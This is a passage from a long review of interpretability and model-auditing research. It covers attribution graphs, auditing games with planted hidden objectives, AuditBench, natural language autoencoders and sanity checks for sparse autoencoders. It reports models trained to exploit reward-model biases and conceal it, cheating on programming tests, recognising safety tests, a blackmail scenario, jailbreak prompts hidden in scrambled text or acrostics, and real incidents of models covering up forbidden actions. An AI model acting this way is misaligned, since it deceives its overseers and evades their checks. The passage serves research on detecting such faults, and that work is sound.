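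Researchers can avoid this problem by using the neurons themselves as nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the most active neurons, with a small learned correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. But graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those built from the best transcoders, so an investigator could trace less of the influence back to the input.

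### Why Claude named the wrong paper

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The answer was plausible because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning. The researchers wanted to know why Haiku named a paper for Karpathy but declined to name one for Josh Batson, one of their colleagues.

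The researchers had already studied simpler questions about which sport someone plays. In those graphs, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default when a user asked Haiku a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The table separates what the researchers observed on each prompt from what happened when they intervened.

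| Person asked about | Observed in the graph or features | Result of changing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin, an unknown name | "Can't answer" active, strengthened by "unfamiliar name" | Activating "known answer" made Haiku name a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" active, suppressing "can't answer" | Suppressing "known answer" sometimes made Haiku sound unsure |
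| Josh Batson | "Can't answer" active, no "known answer" features | Activating "known answer" made Haiku invent an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Some "known answer" features weakly active, suppressing "can't answer" | Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline |

The explanation is that Haiku's familiarity with Karpathy's name switched off the features that would have made it decline, even though it could not name one of his papers. The interventions support this well, because the same features push Haiku towards guessing on one prompt and away from it on another. That would be unlikely if they were unrelated to the original failure.

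These experiments are less convincing as evidence of where the fault is. Suppressing the "known answer" features removes the false claim, but it also damages correct behaviour, making Haiku express doubt on the Jordan question, which it can normally answer. A proper repair would make Haiku distinguish between recognizing a person's name and having information about what that person wrote. The researchers did not find where, or whether, the network makes that distinction. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

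The researchers also needed more than the Karpathy graph to find it. By default, a graph contains only active features, but the important features here, the "can't answer" ones, stayed inactive. The researchers knew to look for them because they had compared questions Haiku could answer with questions it could not. A pipeline's log has the same weakness when an agent fails by not acting.

### How often a graph gives an explanation

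Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They also say that the published cases are successes and that even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. When a graph works, an experienced reader can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing it can take longer.

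This one-quarter figure is not comparable with the 30% of decisive steps that a language model found in full pipeline traces, because the researchers judged for themselves whether they had learned something, and most of the prompts were not failures. They also think a safety check using graphs would quite likely miss an important problem, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

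The tests on the original model also vary in strength. Lindsey and colleagues hold the layers in a chosen range at their altered values, so agreement with the graph inside that range is guaranteed and is not evidence that the graph is correct. They give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. Ameisen and colleagues compared predicted and actual effects more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers. A graph is therefore most reliable for links that span few layers, but a failure may originate many layers before the output.

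### Wrong tokens on ordinary benchmarks

Anthropic's researchers picked prompts they expected to be interesting. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with failures on four standard benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, EvalPlus tests programming, MATH tests mathematics, and GAIA2 tests agents that use simulated apps such as email and calendars. The failures came from small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters on most of the benchmarks and 4 billion on GAIA2.

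For each failure, the researchers looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates and people checked them. They then looked for an alternative token that would have put the answer back on course, and asked why the model preferred the wrong one. This is contrastive attribution, which explains the difference

Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

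and so leaves out whatever made both tokens more likely. The researchers required Δ to be above 1, so that the model clearly preferred the wrong token. Most failures did not yield a clean pair:

| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a clean pair | Average input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |

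On IFEval and GAIA2, the main reason was that the researchers found no single token that would have corrected the answer, which ruled out about two-thirds of the failures. This resembles the pipeline failures in which correcting one step did not make the task succeed. A small model may also be unable to recover after a good token.

Training transcoders for every model and applying them to long inputs would have taken a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues used a different kind of graph. Its nodes are whole residual-stream vectors, one for each layer and token. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from Δ and assigns each vector a share of the difference, roughly by multiplying the vector by the gradient of Δ. A positive share favours the wrong token. These graphs need no extra training. They show which tokens and layers mattered, but not what the network represented there, because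 their nodes have no labels.

In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style with no commas, and the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, as it did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but it did not. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Of 57 clean failures from the three benchmarks with short inputs, the researchers judged that 34 could be explained from the input tokens alone.

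The full graph helped with some of the other cases. One user asked a model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", a word from the instructions, where it should have opened the brackets. Both options had strong support from the input. In the graph, support for the brackets rose sharply at layer 16 and briefly exceeded support for "First", but layers 18, 20 and 23 then added more support for "First". The graph shows an investigator where the brackets lost their lead, but the investigator still has to find out why those later layers favoured "First".

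A substantial share of the MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the smallest model had to give the next digit of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and chose 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues think explaining this error would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, because adding up a whole vector's contribution hides the arithmetic inside it.

Many of the explanations also depend on judgement. Before two annotators discussed their categories, they agreed on whether and how a failure was explained in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Agreement rose to 88% on a later set of programming failures. In a separate test of 60 failures, the researchers hid the highest-scoring input tokens until the model stopped choosing its original wrong token. This worked in every case, after an average of 1.7 tokens were hidden. The scores therefore identify influential tokens,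 but the test does not show that the fault lay in those tokens, because the model only had to choose a different token, even if that was also wrong.

### Detecting errors from the shape of a graph

Reading graphs by hand takes too long when a model writes thousands of reasoning steps. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could recognise a wrong step without anyone interpreting the features. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each step in its written solutions. They calculated summary statistics from each graph, such as the number of active features, their strength and influence, how densely they were connected, and how certain the model was of its output. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step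 was correct.

The experiments used artificial problems in Boolean logic and arithmetic, where a program could check every step, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a stronger language model labelled the steps and people reviewed many of the labels. The table shows the percentage of the time each method would rank a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

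| Test problems | Best rival method | Graphs, trained on the same task | Graphs, trained on one other task | Graphs, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 45.8–61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 55.1–69.6 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4–57.0 | 70.6 |

The competing methods used the model's output probabilities or its raw activations, so the graphs contain extra information about errors. But the classifier transferred poorly between tasks, sometimes doing worse than guessing on a task it hadn't been trained on. This suggests that it had learned signs of error specific to one kind of problem rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this, but a developer would need labelled errors from every kind of work the model does.

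Even with the better scores, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to serve as a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors.

Flagging a step locates an error in the written solution, as a diagnoser does in an agent's log, but it does not locate the cause inside the network. Zhao and colleagues located such a cause in a few cases. In one, the model was asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147.

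Strengthening a feature that had been too weak corrected another error. These repairs show that investigators can use a graph to find a feature that controls a mistake. But two chosen examples don't show how often this works, and a last-layer feature is very close to the output, so it may have passed on a signal to multiply that the network had computed much earlier.

### What a graph leaves out

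Freezing the attention patterns leaves a part of the computation that may contain the fault out of the graph. If the refund model applies last year's policy, its graph could show "60-day limit" leading to "full refund" and then to "$90". The investigator would still not know why an attention head took the limit from the old policy instead of the current one. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem when they gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because "B" appeared in the question, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right option. They investigated further and found three features that marked the correct answer and played a crucial part. They describe many other cases in which this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

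Error nodes cause the most trouble on unusual inputs, where failures are also likely. In one example, a user asked Haiku to write malware but scrambled the spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, and the researchers tried to trace the features behind the refusal. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not find out how Haiku had recognised the request.

A single failure can involve several things that an attribution graph leaves out. Another prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked Haiku to spell it out and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and began to comply, then stopped after a sentence. The graph for the first token showed that Haiku had assembled the word letter by letter, without representing its meaning. This explains why it did not refuse at once, but not why it carried on after writing the word. Lindsey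 and colleagues suspected that Haiku had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something. When they strongly activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, Haiku could refuse immediately, but only if they let the attention patterns change. That experiment gave the best evidence about this part of the failure, but the graph could not represent it because it holds attention patterns fixed.

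Each graph also explains only one output token on one prompt. That may be enough when the failure is a single wrong number, such as "90". In a long answer, someone first has to find the token where the answer went wrong, and most failures in the benchmark study had no token that met the researchers' conditions. An explanation of one customer's refund may not apply to the next customer's, because different features may be active.

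Agents make the problem of scale much worse. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, the typical GAIA2 input of 12,374 tokens would contain about 2.9 million active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Tan and colleagues had to give up individual features to handle the GAIA2 inputs, and each graph still covered only one token of one step in the agent's run.

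## Model auditing

Building an attribution graph requires a prompt and a wrong token to explain, but auditors often start with neither. They have a model that seems to work and want to know whether training gave it a habit or aim its developers did not intend.

Suppose the refund model pays $90 because it learned in training to give the answers customers would rate highest. On the jacket request, this looks the same as applying last year's policy. An investigator who traces the "$90" through the network may find a "full refund" feature, which fits both explanations. To choose between them, she has to examine other requests, for example to see whether the model is more generous to customers who mention writing a review. One run can't establish a motive, because a motive is something many outputs have in common. She also has to think to look for it, since it may affect only a few customers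 and the model may give a false reason when she asks.

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well investigators can audit a model. One group trains a behaviour or motive into a model, and a second group, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can score the second. An investigator can describe a motive correctly without identifying any part of the network, so winning is not quite localization as defined here. But if the motive came from training, a correct description can lead developers to the data that caused it.

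### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it was trained to do this. The researchers first trained it on text that included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes and answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

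*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. The clearest evidence comes from a later study in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data for incriminating text.

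Searching the training data is still a useful way to find a motive, because developers usually have that data and would need to make the correction there. But the search could fail if the relevant documents are very rare, or if the motive came from a combination of many documents, none of which states it.

### AuditBench

Results from one target model may not apply to others. AuditBench (February 2026) therefore contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances: one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

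Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models. Two learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers collected confessions, removed anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, which made confessions even rarer.

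The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The default set allowed only ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool.

Most of the prompting tools give the target something unusual to continue. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes it write the user's message instead of its own. Text completion gives it plain text without conversation formatting. The researchers also made automated versions of all three, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the results. Another tool, Petri, provided summaries of 50 conversations in which a different agent had tested the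 target for worrying behaviour.

The five interpretability tools were a sparse autoencoder (SAE), two kinds of steering, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens is the layer-by-layer readout used in the study of wrong signs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| What the agent had besides chat | Found the behaviour |
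|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Activation oracles and the other kind of steering, which pushed the target towards confessing, were the best interpretability tools. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The average effect of the five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

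| Source of the behaviour | Confessions used as negative examples | Average change from adding an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | No | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Yes | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | No | Less than 1 point |
| Example conversations | Yes | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so across all 56 models the gains and losses almost cancel out.

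Training on documents probably makes a behaviour easier to find because the model has learned a written description of it. Automated text completion suits such models especially well because it has them produce the kind of text they trained on. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models without negative examples and 82.6% on document-trained models with negative examples. Its overall score of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that learned from conversations. On the hardest group, which learned from both conversations and negative examples, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

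Nobody knows which kind of training best matches how a commercial model might acquire a bad motive. The target in the 2025 game learned about its motive from documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds of model to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which could make all planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

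### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE returned features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this kind of cheating. Another target became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

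Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it was testing ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it identify the models that defer too much to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but made it worse at identifying the models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering models towards honesty hurt the agent's results more, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

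The agent often ignored the tools it was given. For example, it did not use the simple version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Automation helped so much partly because the agent no longer had to think of good prompts.

The interpretability tools did help in some cases. On a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about particular laws, and the answers revealed the bias. But it did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and 15 of 16 with either automated prefilling or text completion.

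These failures reflect the auditor's limits as much as the tools' limits. A stronger agent might have connected programming problems with cheating on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Better agents would probably also use the prompting tools better, so it is hard to predict which kind of tool would gain more.

### Turning activations into text

An SAE gives an auditor a list of separate features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes a whole activation vector in a few short passages. It consists of two language models that begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector *h* in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and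 tries to reproduce the vector. Training aims to minimise the average squared distance between the two vectors:

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here AR(*z*) is the vector that the reconstructor produces. The reconstructor learns from its errors by comparing this vector with the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, without labels for what the activation means. It tries out explanations and gets a higher reward for those that lead to smaller errors.

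The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

*h̄* is the average activation, so an NLA that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from *h̄*, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so, like SAEs, they lose part of each activation.

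The loss doesn't require the explanations to be readable, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text even as the score improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. They also checked whether the finished explanations contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

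The summaries may also have introduced a bias. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from text alone, without seeing any activations, and was told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stopped. The verbalizer therefore first learned to imitate plausible guesses. Its explanations may sound like convincing accounts of the model's reasoning partly because of this stage, so a convincing style is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

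### False claims in the explanations

For the jacket request, an NLA might describe the activation at "60" as "a generous returns policy, probably leading to a full refund, for a customer with a broken zip". The investigator can reread the request and see that it doesn't mention a zip. Real NLAs make such mistakes at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a man and a carrot, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text.

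Most of the NLA's false claims are at least related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. The training method may partly explain this kind of error, because it penalizes a wrong name only slightly if the reconstructor still produces nearly the right vector. Removing true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes than to details, and to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. They also check important findings with other methods, such as the attribution graph they used when Opus 4.6 ignored the answer from a rigged tool.

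These rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. If the explanation is that the model treats last year's policy as current, the investigator can't look this up, and nobody has shown that claims about a model's reasoning are wrong at the same rate as claims about its input.

Researchers can test such a claim by editing it. They gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that included a formula rewarding even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not specify which number to choose, so this is good evidence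 that the explanation had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A similar edit to make Opus 4.6 rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" worked only about half the time.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether explanations could show that a model had recognised a safety test without saying so. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and checked whether any of the explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports such references on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions, but in less than 1% of ordinary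 conversations with Claude. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one.

The method also missed some obvious cases. In a scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model's written responses mentioned a test more often than the sampled explanations did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this, but explanations of tokens right next to the model's own remarks about a test also failed to mention one. So even if the explanations never mention a test, an auditor can't conclude that the model believed the situation was real.

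### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then reused the target from the 2025 game to test whether an agent could win without access to the target's training data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to do more than list the target's odd behaviours; it had to show that the target had learned that these were documented errors of reward models.

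According to Anthropic, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer, and used the NLA to examine that answer. The NLA's explanations described the chocolate as an example of a known bias in reward models.

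The SAE didn't reliably help, with or without training data. It had features for individual behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An SAE can only show an auditor concepts that are in its dictionary, and general text contains little about the biases of reward models. The NLA can combine ordinary words to describe ideas that were not in its training data. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found, but mainly helped by connecting a behaviour to the motive behind it.

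When the agent had only the training data from the first stage, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. It did worse with the data from all the stages, because it seemed to assume that the problem came from later training and searched mainly there. The NLA improved the agent's results when it had all the data, but not when it had only the first stage's.

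The agent still failed at least 85% of the time, and there are reasons to be cautious even about the 12–15% success rate. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer often mentioned the individual behaviours but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use, and might have to train several NLAs. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change makes it harder to compare the results with earlier ones.

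The NLA also had the advantage of starting as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. This makes its explanations harder to interpret. They sometimes named the study even when the prompt was a general question like "What is your hidden goal?" The researchers think training the NLA brought out information already stored in the target. If so, these explanations are strong evidence that the target had learned about the study, but weaker evidence that this information caused it to add chocolate to a particular recipe. To test that, an investigator would have to remove the idea of the study from the activations and check whether the recipe still included chocolate.

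### Why Claude replied in Russian

The planted motive was an artificial problem, but Anthropic has also used NLAs to trace a real fault to its source. During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered users who had written only in English in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. A natural guess is that the word "vodka" prompted the switch.

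However, the explanations referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka" and described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the references to each language in the explanations. In every conversation, references to the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed close to zero. This makes it unlikely that the NLA's references to foreign speakers were fabricated, since the fabrications would have had to match the right language each time.

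The model seemed to be looking for signs of a user's native language even when the prompt contained no reasonable clue. The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples were malformed, perhaps because someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn that an English message may need a Russian reply, and that subtle features of the English indicate which language to use. They later found training data that matched this description.

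The NLA showed that the model had settled on a language early, but the researchers still had to work out what kind of training example could cause this. The explanations ruled out the obvious theory about vodka and gave the researchers a specific kind of error to look for, though another engineer might have suspected mismatched translations just from seeing English questions with Russian answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it's hard to imagine what they could have asked an activation oracle to get the same result, because they would have had to suspect the answer already.

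Correcting the suspect data, retraining the model and seeing whether the failure stops is a stronger test of a theory than finding data that fits it, though such data is also good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test on an accidental fault in AuditBench. Some of their models continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. Of the 2,240 audit transcripts in which this happened, 2,235 came from models trained with confessions as negative examples. The researchers checked the data for that stage of training and found that, on average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of responses flagged for this problem in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

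Developers can trace a fault to a training stage without looking inside the network by comparing the outputs of otherwise similar models trained with and without that stage. They usually train even a monolithic model in separate stages and can keep the data from each. When a fault comes from training, those records can help locate it, somewhat as an execution trace does for a pipeline, but they can't show which step went wrong in a particular run.

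### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now spends more of its time on such investigations. The team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks, but it now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

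Anthropic made the change partly because its models have caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Developers need to find the causes of these incidents and explain them to the public. Lindsey also expects models' written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

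AuditBench's finding that prompting works best calls for some caution because its targets were versions of a much older model, and prompting may work less well on models that do more of their reasoning internally.

Lindsey thinks a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its production models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The computation required also limits how widely investigators can use NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer texts, including the average input in the GAIA2 agent benchmark.

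## Tests in which the right location is known

Researchers can score an auditing game because they know the correct answer, but they rarely have a known answer for scoring a localization. If an investigator concludes that a head in layer 40 carried the old policy's limit into the refund model's output, nobody has a list of the model's true mechanisms to check her conclusion against. Patching, steering and feature labels can all show that her account fits the model's behaviour, but a wrong account may fit it too.

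Researchers measure how often methods go wrong by creating cases where they know the answer. They generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves, train a network to contain a particular circuit, or plant a fault in a working model. They also rerun a method with part of it replaced by random numbers. This control shows how high the method can score without finding anything, though it doesn't reveal the right answer.

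### Artificial data with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test whether SAEs find the features they are meant to find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. The superposition hypothesis assumes this structure. They then trained four common types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

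When every feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 counted as a match. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9%.

The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real models. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE with thousands of directions in a 100-dimensional space can approximate most vectors without using the directions that produced them.

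The bias towards common features matters for finding faults because a failure on an unusual request may depend on a rare concept. An SAE would probably miss a feature for "policy replaced last March", for example, because that feature would seldom be active on general text.

Real features also tend to occur together, whereas these were independent. On a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

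### Partly random dictionaries on a real model

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. In one control, they fixed every *d*ᵢ (the direction an SAE adds to rebuild the vector) at random and trained the rest. In another, they fixed every *e*ᵢ (the direction it uses to detect a feature) at random instead. In a third, they let each *d*ᵢ move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

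The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection measures how accurately a single feature picks out texts of a given kind, such as positive reviews. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps feature values between two cities to try to change one fact, such as the country, without changing others. Its score is the average of success at changing that fact and success at preserving the others.

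| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| *d* kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| *d* random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| *e* random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two versions' features were also about equally easy to label. When a language model used a feature's label to predict which passages would activate that feature, its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the version with *d* kept near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves.

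The results are less damaging to SAEs than the headline comparison suggests, partly because that comparison uses the best control for each measure, and no single control matched the trained SAE on all of them. The closest control is also less random than it sounds, because training can still move a direction a long way towards a real feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Labels depend on what activates a feature, which *e* determines, and training could change *e* freely in both controls that restricted *d*. When *e* was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

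The editing scores also have a different baseline, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 for leaving all the other facts alone. The 0.55 for a fixed random *d* is therefore close to no effect, while the trained SAE's 0.72 shows a real effect. On a later layer of the same model, even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish it from an edit that changes nothing. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

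Still, a readable label and a successful edit are weaker evidence than they seem, because a partly random dictionary can often produce both. An investigator who traces a wrong refund to a "60-day limit" feature could repeat her analysis with such a dictionary. If it yields an equally convincing feature, she has little reason to trust the first one.

### Circuits that reproduce a model's output

A circuit is a set of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them that carries out a task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and choosing the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

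Their test turns activation patching round. It keeps the circuit as it is and replaces the activations everywhere else with those from a second input, usually one with a different answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

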